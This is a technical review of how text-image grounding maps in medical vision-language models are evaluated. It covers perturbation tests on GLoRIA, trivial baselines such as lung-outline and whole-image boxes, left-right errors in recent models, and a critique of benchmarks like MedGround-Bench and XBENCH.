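McInerney and colleagues made five changes and named the subset on which each should matter most. The table shows how four of them would affect AUROC in the 100-unit example. The row for shuffled targets uses the four-sentence report. The other rows use a left-lung sentence from the 100-sentence test set, in which one-lung sentences and small findings are split equally between the two sides.

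| Change | Subset | Lung outline | Perfect map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "left" and "right" | One Lung | 0.83 → 0.83 | 1 → 0.33 |
| Shuffle the targets within a report | MDRB | 0.72 → 0.72 | 1 → 0.63 |
| Substitute a random sentence | Abnormal | 0.83 → 0.83 | 1 → 0.77 |
| Substitute a random target from another image | Abnormal | 0.83 → 0.94 | 1 → 0.72 |

**Swapping left and right** replaces every "left" with "right" and every "right" with "left". Sentences that name no side stay the same, so their $\Delta$ is zero even for a perfect map. If only half the sentences in the subset name a side, a perfect map's average fall shrinks from 0.67 to 0.33. Scoring only the sentences whose wording changed avoids this.

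The swapped sentence is usually false, so the correct response is debatable. If the only effusion is on the right and the sentence now places it on the left, a map could reasonably mark the left side, mark nothing, or stay on the real effusion as the closest match. In that last case, the test would wrongly indicate that the model had not used the sentence.

**Shuffling the targets within a report** avoids this problem because every sentence remains true. McInerney and colleagues note that it is equivalent to shuffling the sentences. A model that ignores the text makes one map for the whole report. Shuffling only changes the order in which that map is scored against the same targets, so the model's mean score can't change. This also holds for an abnormality detector that outscores the lung outline using the image alone.

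On average, a random shuffle leaves one sentence per report with its own target. In a two-sentence report, the shuffle changes nothing half the time. If every sentence must get another sentence's target, the perfect map's average in the example falls to 0.50 instead of 0.63.

**Random sentences**, drawn from the rest of the dataset, are a weaker test than they seem because 70 of the 100 sentences in the example are about both lungs. If the original target is the left lung, a perfect map for one of these sentences still covers it and scores 0.83. If the original sentence was also about both lungs, a perfect map's score falls by only about 0.1. The score on a full test set can therefore fall only slightly even when the model reads the sentences well, so the Abnormal subset is a better test.

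**Random boxes** replace the target with one from another patient's X-ray to test whether the map follows the image. The outline's score rises in the table because every patient in the example has identical lungs and most random targets cover both. Real lungs differ in size and position, so a map that follows an individual patient's anatomy should score lower with random boxes.

This change also breaks the link with the sentence, because the new box usually belongs to a different kind of finding. Replacing a left-lung box with another patient's left-lung box would be a cleaner test of whether the model uses the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* describes the reverse experiment, keeping the question and swapping the X-ray.

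The fifth change replaces the condition in a sentence and keeps the location. This is hard to do reliably in a radiologist's own prose, so McInerney and colleagues first used templates to rebuild the sentences from the Chest ImaGenome labels, for example "There is pleural effusion in the right lung and right costophrenic angle". They then replaced the condition with another that occurs at the same locations elsewhere in the dataset.

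### What happened to the maps

For GLoRIA, only the random boxes clearly lowered AUROC. Swapping "left" and "right" in the sentence made a negligible difference, and replacing the sentence with a random one from another report made almost none. The swap's small effect could be explained by one word having little weight in an average over the whole sentence, but this can't explain the result for random sentences, where every word changed. McInerney and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect the image.

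AUROC is sensitive here to even small differences in brightness, because it depends only on how the pixels rank. Suppose a map highlights both lungs but makes the named one very slightly brighter. Its AUROC is 1 before the swap and 0.67 after it. If GLoRIA's maps had consistently been brighter on the named side, AUROC would probably have shown it.

Three of the retrained variants responded more to the swap. The variant tuned on 30 examples with boxes responded most, followed by the one with the "No Attn" token and then the one trained only on sentences describing an abnormality. These three were also the most sensitive to shuffled targets and random sentences, but in those tests the abnormal-only variant responded more than the "No Attn" one. McInerney and colleagues still found all three less intuitive than they should be.

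The rebuilt sentences explicitly name the anatomical location of a finding that is present and give no location for a negative finding, as in "There is no pneumonia". The X-ray and the target stay the same. GLoRIA's AUROC barely changed, from 69.07% to 69.28%, but that of the variant tuned on 30 examples rose from 63.90% to 68.38% on all sentences and from 61.61% to 67.92% on One Lung. Clearer location words probably helped the tuned variant, which had learned from locations.

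McInerney and colleagues drew no conclusion from the test with swapped conditions, because the swap considerably affected even the model trained on random sentences, which could not have learned what any condition looks like. The test also has no obvious correct result. If the sentence still names the right costophrenic angle and the new condition can occur there, a good map need not move much.

Results on the random boxes need a different caution because the boxes change the size of the target, which is why they raised average precision on MDRB, as described earlier. Changing the sentence leaves the target alone, so the chance-level score stays the same and any change in the score has to come from the map.

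### How far the map moves

McInerney and colleagues also compared the maps directly. For each X-ray they took the attention weights $p$ for the true sentence and $q$ for a random one, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The divergence is zero if the two maps are identical. It depends on which map comes first, so they used a symmetric version that combines both directions.

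Suppose a map puts 60% of its weight on the left lung and 40% on the right, spread evenly within each. If a new sentence reverses these shares, the divergence is 0.08 in either direction. If the shares instead change from 99% and 1% to 1% and 99%, the divergence is 4.5.

The average for GLoRIA was 0.08. This looks tiny, but a softmax map that is nearly flat can't move far. The maximum entropy of a map with $M$ regions is $\ln M$, and the divergence of a map from a flat one is

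$$D(p \,\|\, \text{flat}) = \ln M - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the map's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its weight. With 361 regions, the maximum is 5.889. GLoRIA's average entropy was 5.828, about the same as that of a map spread evenly over 340 of the 361 regions. The last column of the table applies this formula to the entropies that McInerney and colleagues report.

| Model | True against random sentence | True sentence against a flat map |
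|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GLoRIA retrained | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Retrained with random words hidden | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Retrained on abnormal sentences only | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Retrained, then tuned on 30 annotated examples | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Retrained on random sentences | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two columns rise together, so part of the difference between the models is in sharpness. As with information gain, matching the models' sharpness before comparing them would be fairer.

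GLoRIA's divergence of 0.08 is larger than its distance of 0.06 from a flat map, so the text did alter what little pattern there was. But the changes had almost no effect on AUROC, so they had little to do with where the target was. The divergence doesn't show this, because a map that shifts from the left lung to a corner of the image can score as high as one that shifts to the right lung.

The test also doesn't account for cases where the map should stay the same. Two sentences that both rule out an effusion have the same target, so a good model would give them similar maps. Swapping in a random sentence should change the map more on One Lung, where the random sentence usually refers to a different place. Yet GLoRIA's divergence on One Lung was also 0.08, and the variant tuned on 30 examples had a slightly lower divergence on One Lung (0.15) than on all sentences (0.17).

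The model trained on random sentences had an entropy of 5.889, so its maps were flat to three decimal places. Its AUROC of 38.88% must therefore come from the order of nearly identical values. On such a flat map, a tiny numerical change can reorder many pixels and shift the AUROC without visibly changing the map, which might explain the model's odd response to swapped conditions.

Like the divergence, a fall in the overlap score doesn't show whether the map moved to the correct region, because any move away from the original target lowers the score. Scoring the new map against the new target as well addresses this. For two sentences from one report, both targets are known, and each map should score higher on its own target than on the other. For a left-right swap, Chest ImaGenome usually supplies the matching box on the other side.

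### Choosing the right sentence

A model can pick the correct sentence for an X-ray without locating the finding. For example, it can choose between "Small left pleural effusion" and "The lungs are clear" by detecting only that something is wrong.

McInerney and colleagues measured how often a model scored the true sentence higher than a random one, using the same word and region vectors that produce the maps. The variant trained with hidden words did best, at 78.9%, followed by GLoRIA retrained without hidden words at 70.2% and the variant tuned on 30 examples at 67.2%. On the One Lung subset, the hidden-word variant reached 82.5% and the tuned variant 59.6%. Yet changing the text had relatively little effect on the hidden-word variant's maps and the most effect on the tuned variant's maps.

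This task also needs a baseline. The model trained on random sentences, using its whole-image and whole-sentence vectors, was close to chance on all sentences but chose correctly 60.6% of the time on the Abnormal subset. This is probably because the true sentence in that subset always describes an abnormality and the random alternative often doesn't, so a slight preference for sentences that describe abnormalities is enough to beat 50%. Drawing the alternative from the same subset would remove this advantage. Using the true sentence with left and right swapped as the alternative would make the task harder still, because the model could no longer choose correctly just by detecting the finding.

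### Rewriting phrases about photographs

In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) combined subsets and perturbations in a single test. They were following up the finding by Cirik and colleagues that shuffling the words of a phrase barely lowers a model's accuracy. They used RefCOCOg, a collection of photographs with phrases that each describe one object.

They built three test sets:

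1. They shuffled the words of every test phrase and asked five people to pick the object it described. If at least three were right, the phrase went into Ref-Easy. This was the case for 8,034 phrases, or 83.7%.
2. The other 1,568 phrases, for which word order seemed to matter, became Ref-Hard.
3. For each phrase in Ref-Hard, they took the objects that people had most often confused with the target. Other people wrote new phrases for these objects, keeping most of the original words. After a check by three more people, 3,704 phrases remained and became Ref-Adv.

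For example, "The blue bike behind the red car" became "The red car behind the blue bike". The photograph and the words are the same, but the correct answer is now the car. A model that ignores word order will tend to choose the same object both times.

| Model | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 67.1% | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| CMN | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| MattNet | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% |
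| ViLBERT | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| People (100 phrases per set) | 98% | 95% | 96% |

CMN lost only 1 point between Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard but another 19 on the rewritten phrases, so Ref-Hard alone was not enough to test how well it handles word order. Ref-Hard contains ordinary phrases from the same source as the training data, so a model can still succeed there by choosing the kinds of object that are usually the target. The rewriting makes a different object correct and removes that advantage.

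Ref-Adv phrases are also longer, averaging 11.4 words compared with 8.0 in Ref-Easy, and less like the training data. These differences may explain some of the drop. But people did about as well on Ref-Adv as on Ref-Hard, so the phrases are clear enough.

Suppose each original sentence had one rewritten version. A model that always gave the same answer to both could be right on at most one of them, so its accuracies on the two sets could total at most 100%. GroundNet's total is 97% and ViLBERT's is 143%. The sets don't actually match one to one, but the totals suggest that ViLBERT often changed its answer correctly. Akula and colleagues raised ViLBERT's accuracy on Ref-Adv to 73.9% by also training it on questions about how objects in a picture relate to each other.

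Newer models do better on RefCOCOg overall but still lose accuracy on its harder phrases. *BARE* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort 9,482 test phrases by difficulty, based on the photograph, the target box and the phrase.

| Model | Easy (4,109) | Medium (4,517) | Hard (856) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimVG | 85.8% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| HiVG | 87.0% | 71.7% | 63.2% |
| OneRef | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.6% |
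| BARE | 90.7% | 78.4% | 71.7% |

BARE's overall accuracy of 83.2% hides a 19-point drop from easy to hard phrases, because only 9% of the phrases are hard. These results can't show how much of the drop comes from language. A phrase may count as hard because the scene is crowded, and Li and colleagues didn't rewrite the phrases to see whether the models would choose a different object. Their hard set and Ref-Hard also use different selection rules, so the similar accuracies of BARE and ViLBERT on them don't mean there has been no progress.

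### Removing the text from medical models

Several recent medical studies change the text given to segmentation models, which outline a structure or a lesion. They usually score the outline with the Dice coefficient, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

$$\text{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

*T-Gated Adapter* (2026) describes a model that clearly depends on its text. The model outlines 13 organs in medical scans when given their names. Its mean Dice was 0.704 with the correct name, 0.005 with a blank prompt and 0.011 with the name of a different organ. The score for correct names is strong evidence on its own, because the organs lie in different places in the same scan and no single outline could match them all.

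In other cases, most of the model's accuracy comes from the image. *Text-Guided Medical Image Segmentation via Residual Aggregation and Dense Alignment Representations* (2026) tests a model called RADAR on two sets of lung infection images. Removing the text lowered Dice by 7.22 and 7.67 points, and incorrect text lowered it further. Synonyms and mild noise had a relatively small effect. The synonym test is a useful control, because a model that reacted as strongly to a synonym as to a wrong location would be responding to wording rather than meaning.

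In *Characterizing Text Branch Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Segmentation via Evidence Decoupling*, Liu, Zhu and Shi (2026) trained segmentation models on top of existing image-text models, including CLIP and a medical version, MedCLIP. They then removed the text, replaced it with another sample's description, or deleted only the location words. The table gives Dice in percent.

| Model and images | Original text | No text | Random text | No location words |
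|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, brain tumours on MRI | 91.6 | 40.8 | 60.1 | 90.9 |
| MedCLIP, breast ultrasound | 82.4 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 71.6 |
| MedCLIP, skin lesions | 93.7 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| CLIP, skin lesions | 92.4 | 49.4 | 85.4 | 90.6 |

On brain tumours, removing all the text lowered MedCLIP's score by 51 points, but removing only the location words lowered it by less than 1 point. So a large drop after removing all the text doesn't prove that the model uses the position given in the text. On breast ultrasound, removing the location words lowered the score by 11 points.

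Removing the description lowered CLIP's score on skin lesions by 43 points, while replacing it with a description of another patient's lesion lowered the score by only 7. Most of the 43-point drop therefore seems to come from giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input, the same problem with empty text that came up in the discussion of baselines.

The source of the descriptions also matters. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) studies prompts that researchers compute from the annotated outline, and criticises an earlier experiment with five image-text models for not examining how its captions were made. If a caption takes its size and location words from the correct answer, a drop in score without the caption shows that the model uses text, but it overstates how much an ordinary report would help.

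### Left and right in recent models

The inability to tell left from right doesn't seem to come from the image features. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that classifiers using the image features of four models, including MedGemma, distinguished right-only from left-only findings with an AUROC between 0.898 and 0.924. A model can therefore have the side in its image features and still fail to connect it with the word "left" or "right".

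In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested whether general models use the image when a question names two organs. They randomly rotated and flipped slices from abdominal CT scans and asked questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?". All four models were right about half the time, which is chance level for these questions.

On questions about left and right, GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time, but they matched the organs' usual positions 75.7% of the time. When the questions identified the organs only by letters printed on them in the image, its accuracy according to the image rose above 85%. So GPT-4o could compare positions, but it answered largely from general knowledge when the questions named the organs. This is the reverse of GLoRIA's failure, because here the text influenced the output more than the image did.

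More recent models vary widely. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around a named organ or abnormality in a medical image. They counted how often the centre of the box fell in the wrong half of the image for 56 requests that named a side, such as "Left Kidney".

| Model | Wrong side |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% |
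| Qwen-VL-Max | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.1% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% |

A model that ignored the word "left" or "right" would choose the wrong side about 50% of the time if both sides were equally common. GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus were wrong much more often, so they probably used the word but took "left" to mean the left of the picture. By convention, the patient's left side appears on the right of a medical image. Choosing the correct side is also only a small part of localisation. GPT-5.5 never chose the wrong side, but its mean IoU over all 418 requests was 0.24, compared with 0.10 for a fixed box at the centre.

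*MedGround* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It used a model to check whether descriptions of X-rays matched their boxes, and the model rejected valid descriptions that mentioned a side. When the model was reminded of the viewing convention, the share it accepted rose from 88.95% to 97.22%. The same confusion appears outside medicine. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), 17 of 18 models did no better than chance at telling which side of a bird a body part was on, even when they had named the part correctly. The exception was the only model trained to point at things. Stronger models chose the mirror image more often.

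Models can also favour one side regardless of the question. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0% of left-right questions, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%. Such a model scores higher on a test with more left-sided targets.

Asking for each side of the same image in turn separates these failures. An ordinary chest X-ray shows both lungs, so "left lung" and "right lung" are both valid requests. A model that uses the word and follows the left-right convention gets both right, one that uses the word but mirrors the image gets both wrong, and one that always marks the same side gets exactly one right. Guessing each side at random would get both right a quarter of the time. A heatmap can be scored the same way by taking the side with more heat as its answer. An outline of both lungs favours neither side,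 so it would do no better than guessing.

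## Reading published scores

Papers that report overlap scores rarely include a lung outline, a whole-image box or a swapped sentence for comparison, but their published figures are often enough to estimate what a trivial baseline would have scored. Such estimates are possible for McInerney and colleagues' tests of GLoRIA, a 2026 benchmark of explanations for yes-or-no answers, and a 2025 comparison of seven image-text models. Figures marked "calculated" below combine published numbers and do not appear in the papers.

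### GLoRIA on the three subsets

The table shows how GLoRIA and the model trained on random sentences score on all sentences and on each subset.

| Sentences | GLoRIA, AUROC | Random-sentence model, AUROC | GLoRIA, average precision | Random-sentence model, average precision | Ratio of the average precisions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.07% | 38.88% | 51.68% | 30.55% | 1.69 |
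| Abnormal | 69.51% | 41.10% | 48.29% | 28.16% | 1.71 |
| One Lung | 65.48% | 41.15% | 38.68% | 22.45% | 1.72 |
| MDRB | 65.01% | 41.47% | 36.96% | 21.60% | 1.71 |

GLoRIA's average precision falls by 25% on One Lung and 28% on MDRB, but the random-sentence model's falls by similar amounts, 27% and 29%. GLoRIA's stays at about 1.7 times the random-sentence model's throughout, so the drops alone don't show that its original score was inflated. Smaller targets may explain most of the drop, since they lower the average precision of almost any map.

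AUROC is better evidence here because an uninformative map scores 50% whatever the size of the target. GLoRIA's AUROC falls by 3.6 points on One Lung and 4.1 on MDRB, while the random-sentence model's rises by 2.3 and 2.6. Both models move about a fifth of the way towards 50% (calculated). This would be expected if both maps mainly separate the lungs from the background, with GLoRIA giving higher values to the lungs and the other model to the edges. When a sentence refers to only one lung, the other lung counts as outside the target, so separating lungs from background moves AUROC less far from 50%.

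The 100-unit image shows the same effect. The earlier map with 10 marked units at the edge has an AUROC of 0.40 for both lungs and 0.43 for one lung. The reverse map, which marks everything except those 10 units, falls from 0.60 to 0.57. This drop is close to GLoRIA's, although the map uses neither the sentence nor the outline of the lungs.

McInerney and colleagues describe GLoRIA as significantly worse on One Lung and MDRB but give no confidence intervals. Under the assumptions used earlier for a subset of 300 sentences, the margin of error on MDRB alone would be about ±3.6 points, nearly as large as the drop.

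GLoRIA's AUROC rose by 0.4 points on the Abnormal subset, which excludes negative findings. If the score had come mostly from sentences like "No effusion", it should have fallen. The subset still includes findings that affect both lungs, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from large targets.

### Checking the scores against each other

GLoRIA's IoU for the top 10% of pixels follows a third pattern, rising from 6.69% on all sentences to 8.05% on One Lung, then falling to 6.37% on MDRB. The rise on One Lung doesn't mean the maps are better there, because changing the target from two lungs to one also raises the highest possible IoU. That maximum doubles in the 100-unit example, whereas GLoRIA's IoU rises by only a fifth.

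Some of the IoU figures also conflict with the precision figures in the same appendix. If a map's top 30% of pixels have a precision of 40%, their overlap with the target covers 12% of the image. The combined area can't exceed the whole image, so the IoU must be at least 12%. GLoRIA retrained on true sentences has a precision of 40.04% at this cut-off but a reported IoU of 4.21%, so the two figures can't both describe the top 30% of pixels. Ties may be responsible, since these maps are almost flat and a cut-off that drops tied pixels would keep fewer than 30%. The original GLoRIA's figures at 10% are consistent, as its IoU of 6.69% is just above the minimum of 5.92% (calculated).

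The paper's text also does not match its table of precision scores. According to the text, a variant trained with masked words has a precision above 70%. In the table, the two masked variants score 20.69% and 27.79% for the top 5% of pixels, and the variant tuned on 30 annotated examples scores 73.15%. Anyone quoting such a result should take it from the table and check it against the other metrics.

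The choice of metric changes which model ranks first. GLoRIA has a higher AUROC than the variant tuned on 30 examples (69.07% vs. 63.90%) but a lower average precision (51.68% vs. 52.80%). The tuned variant responded most to changes in the sentence, so ranking by AUROC alone would put the less responsive model ahead.

### Smaller boxes and a radiologist's opinion

The way the boxes are drawn can also inflate a map's score. GLoRIA's scores fell when McInerney and colleagues trimmed the whole-lung boxes, but the other models' scores did not all change in the same way.

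| Model | AUROC, all boxes | AUROC, trimmed boxes | Average precision, all boxes | Average precision, trimmed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA | 69.07% | 64.67% | 51.68% | 32.79% |
| Retrained, then tuned on 30 annotated examples | 63.90% | 61.98% | 52.80% | 35.27% |
| Retrained with the "No Attn" token | 57.00% | 57.10% | 41.80% | 28.43% |
| Retrained on abnormal sentences only | 55.89% | 57.83% | 43.42% | 29.42% |

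Every model lost about a third of its average precision, as expected, because the targets shrank. AUROC separates the models better. It rises if a map is brighter in the specific region than in the rest of the lung, and only the variant trained on abnormal sentences clearly gained. GLoRIA's lead over that variant fell from 13.2 points to 6.8 (calculated), so about half of the original lead depended on the whole-lung boxes. The random-sentence model is missing from the trimmed results, so we can't tell how much average precision a poor map would have lost.

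McInerney and colleagues also asked a radiologist to rate the maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had made them. GLoRIA's mean rating for recall was 3.1, where 3 means that the map covers 40 to 60% of the region of interest. Its mean for precision was 1.8, where 2 means that 20 to 40% of the highlighted area is relevant. Its mean for intuitiveness was 1.7, where 2 means that the map has very little in common with an intuitive one.

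The radiologist chose the sentences before seeing any heatmaps and preferred those about a clearly located abnormality, so the most comparable automatic score is GLoRIA's AUROC of 69.51% on the Abnormal subset. A model can evidently reach an AUROC near 70% even when a radiologist finds its maps close to useless.

The ratings and AUROC also rank the models differently. Among the retrained variants, the one with the "No Attn" token received the highest ratings for precision and intuitiveness. The variant retrained without the token was rated much lower, about the same as the original GLoRIA. Yet the original GLoRIA's AUROC is 12 points higher than the "No Attn" variant's.

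IoU for the top 10% of pixels was the automatic score that correlated best with the intuitiveness ratings, but this was on the "No Attn" variant and may not hold for GLoRIA. The way the maps were displayed could also have strengthened the correlation. When the token took most of the weight, the map became hard to see and the radiologist often rated it 1, and IoU tended to be low in the same cases.

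One radiologist gave all these ratings, based on 50 cases. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, each mean would have a margin of error of about ±0.3. GLoRIA's recall would still be clearly better than its precision, but this margin doesn't include the possibility that another radiologist would use the scale differently.

### A map that marks almost everything

A target region shows where a finding is, but a model may have based its answer on something else. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such cases in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They studied models that take an image and a question and answer in words. Each question asks whether the X-ray shows evidence of a particular finding, and the heatmap is supposed to show what led to the answer.

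Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, keeps a case only if it passes three checks:

1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. When RadEdit, an image-editing model, repaints the marked region to remove the finding, the model's answer flips.
3. When RadEdit repaints everything outside the marked region instead, the answer stays the same.

Xiong and colleagues put 6,170 questions to six models. When the models answered directly, without written reasoning, 1,880 cases passed the checks, or 5.1% of all combinations of question and model (calculated). These cases come from ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR, and two versions of MedGemma produced more than half of them.

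The filter makes the boxes more meaningful because each one marks something the model needed for its answer. But the model may also have used evidence outside the box, and a map may lose points for highlighting it.

The filter also seems to favour large targets. Repainting a larger region is more likely to flip the answer and leaves less background to disturb. More than two anatomical regions were marked in 27.8% of the original ImaGenome questions, compared with 44.7% of the cases that passed. Xiong and colleagues present this as evidence that the filter doesn't exclude findings spread over several regions. It also means a whole-image box probably scores higher after filtering.

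The paper doesn't report a score for such a box in the main results or the appendices. The score for gradient-weighted attention, one of the 11 existing methods tested, is a close substitute. This method multiplies a model's attention weights by gradients. Its boxes have a recall of 99.90% on ImaGenome and 100% on the other two collections, so they almost always contain the entire target.

For such a box, IoU and precision both equal $a/m$, the coverage divided by the fraction of the image inside the box. The published IoUs on the three collections (39.24%, 7.73% and 22.73%) almost exactly match the precisions (39.25%, 7.73% and 22.73%). The boxes may not fill the image, but a much smaller box would be unlikely to contain every target, especially when the findings lie in different places. A whole-image box has the largest possible $m$, so its IoU can't exceed these by more than a rounding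 error.

The method for turning maps into boxes can produce this result even when little of the map is highlighted. Xiong and colleagues keep the pixels above the 90th percentile of the map's non-zero values, find the connected areas and draw the tightest box around each. A one-pixel frame along the edge of a 224 by 224 image would cover 1.8% of the pixels, but its tightest box would be the whole image.

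By IoU, gradient-weighted attention still ranks second of the 12 methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but seventh on VinDr-CXR, where the targets are much smaller. Its IoU over all 1,880 cases is 26.3%, with each collection weighted by its number of cases.

Xiong and colleagues recognised that their fixed cut-off might be unfair to some methods. For three methods, they chose a new cut-off for each model, using 144 separate questions from PadChest-GR. The first method uses the weights from one attention head, a component that computes its own set of attention weights. The second, integrated gradients, adds up gradients while a blank image gradually turns into the X-ray. The third, occlusion, covers small patches of the image and measures the effect on the answer.

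| Method | IoU, fixed cut-off | IoU, tuned cut-off | Recall, fixed cut-off | Recall, tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 14.01% | 25.29% | 22.56% | 70.18% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.24% | 26.40% | 21.62% | 75.53% |
| Occlusion | 20.41% | 25.84% | 41.42% | 67.12% |

Tuning nearly doubled the IoU of two methods, but all three scored within about a point of gradient-weighted attention. Recall also rose sharply, which suggests that the boxes grew. The gains therefore show little improvement in finding the evidence. A rise from 13% to 26% would look like a major advance without the near-whole-image score for comparison.

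### MedFocus and the missing lung box

Xiong and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, MedFocus, which chooses among named parts of the chest instead of scoring pixels:

1. It starts from an X-ray of a healthy chest with 11 marked anatomical regions and maps these regions onto the patient's X-ray. MedSAM, a model for outlining structures in medical images, then refines the outlines.
2. It blacks out the box around each region in turn, as well as four pairs of regions, such as the left and right lungs together.
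3. It measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes each time.
4. It returns the region or pair with the largest effect.

For an answer made up of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), the effect of region $c$ is

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{p(y_t \mid \text{original image})}{p(y_t \mid \text{image without } c)}\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$th token, and each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. The maximum means that only falls in probability count. If $e^{-\Delta_c}$ is at least 0.75 for every region and pair, MedFocus returns the whole image. For a one-token answer, this means that no blackout cuts the answer's probability by more than a quarter.

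| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention, IoU | 39.24% | 7.73% | 22.73% | 26.3% (calculated) |
| MedFocus, IoU | 54.28% | 14.86% | 33.02% | 37.93% |
| MedFocus, corrected (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The corrected scores use gradient-weighted attention as the baseline and an IoU of 100% as the ceiling. MedFocus clearly beats a map that marks almost everything, and its overall precision of 45.37% is much higher than a box covering nearly the whole image could achieve. Its lead over other methods is smaller on VinDr-CXR, where occlusion scores 13.62%.

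In one test of MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues replaced their own method for locating regions with Grounding DINO, a general program that finds objects from a text description. This version had a recall of 99.77% and an IoU of 27.72%, again nearly identical to its precision. Its large boxes almost always contained the whole target, and this alone was enough to beat all three tuned methods.

A box around both lungs would be a harder baseline than the whole image. On ImaGenome, the target includes lung in 767 of the 804 cases. MedFocus also often chooses the lungs, including the left lung in 75.12% of ImaGenome cases and the right lung in 73.51%. It can choose only one region or pair per case, so if whole-image results don't count towards any region, the published frequencies imply that it chose both lungs together in at least 70% of ImaGenome cases. The same calculation gives minimums of 53%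 on PadChest-GR and 49% on VinDr-CXR.

Xiong and colleagues test how well the methods identify cases with evidence in both lungs. On ImaGenome, MedFocus has a recall of 87.8% and a precision of 74.0%, for an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.80. Grad-CAM's F1 score is 0.63. A method that always marked both lungs would have a recall of 100%, and its precision would be the share of cases with evidence in both lungs.

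The paper doesn't give this share, but its other figures limit it. If the share is $b$, MedFocus marks both lungs in $0.878b / 0.740 = 1.19b$ of cases. This can't exceed 1 and, on the same assumption as before, can't be below 0.70. So $b$ is between 0.59 and 0.84, and always marking both lungs would have an F1 score between 0.74 and 0.91. MedFocus may be slightly better than this trivial baseline or considerably worse.

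MedFocus has another advantage on ImaGenome. Its 11 regions use the same anatomical definitions as the annotators' boxes, so the correct answer is often among its options. UNITER had a stronger form of this advantage because it received the patient's own boxes, whereas MedFocus has to estimate where the regions lie, though not work out their shape. MedFocus's lead over gradient-weighted attention is largest on ImaGenome, at 15 points, compared with 10 on PadChest-GR and 7 on VinDr-CXR, where the boxes surround findings.

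In support of MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues show that the region it chooses affects the model's answer. In a subset of cases, blacking out that region reduced the mean probability of the original answer to 0.22, while blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere reduced it only to 0.57. They placed the second area by reflecting the first through the centre of the image and required that the two didn't overlap. That requirement is hard to meet when the region is both lungs, because the reflection of one lung falls largely on the other. The comparison is therefore probably more convincing for smaller regions than for both lungs together, which is the region MedFocus chooses most often.

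Xiong and colleagues conclude that existing methods often fail to identify the evidence behind an answer and that MedFocus is more faithful. Even tuned methods barely match the near-whole-image score, which supports the first conclusion. Checking the second requires scoring a both-lungs box on the same cases and running a test with two different questions about one X-ray. Xiong and colleagues also report that MedFocus marks areas too broad for small findings such as nodules, which they attribute to its list of regions.

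### Enlarged hearts and nodules

*XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared maps from seven image-text matching models on seven X-ray datasets. One of the models, BioMedCLIP, was trained on 15 million pairs of scientific images and text. In the pointing game on ChestX-ray14, it hit 42.47% of enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly) and none of the nodules. Its average over eight findings was 9.05%.

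A location prior could explain this pattern. The heart is always in about the same place, so a map that usually peaks there will hit many enlarged hearts without using the text. Alternatively, an enlarged heart may be easier to see than a nodule because it is large and has a clear outline.

Box sizes help distinguish between these explanations. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, measured 204 of the boxes in ChestX-ray14. Dividing the mean box area for each finding by the image area gives the hit rate of a random point. The table compares this rate with those of BioMedCLIP, CLIP (trained on everyday images) and CARZero, the best model in the comparison.

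| Finding | Random point (calculated) | CLIP | BioMedCLIP | CARZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.5% | 2.53% | 0% | 24.05% |
| Atelectasis | 3.2% | 3.33% | 2.78% | 50.56% |
| Mass | 4.8% | 4.71% | 7.06% | 65.88% |
| Pneumothorax | 5.3% | 4.08% | 2.04% | 42.86% |
| Effusion | 5.9% | 11.11% | 0.65% | 60.13% |
| Infiltration | 11.4% | 11.38% | 4.88% | 74.80% |
| Pneumonia | 15.2% | 1.67% | 12.50% | 75.00% |
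| Enlarged heart | 17.6% | 20.55% | 42.47% | 99.32% |
| Mean | 8.0% | 7.42% | 9.05% | 61.57% |

BioMedCLIP's average is only one percentage point higher than a random point's. Without the enlarged hearts, its average falls to 4.3%, compared with 6.6% for a random point (calculated). But chance hits can't account for its 42.47% on enlarged hearts. The percentages for enlarged hearts all fit a total of 146 images, which would give that score a margin of about 8 percentage points either way.

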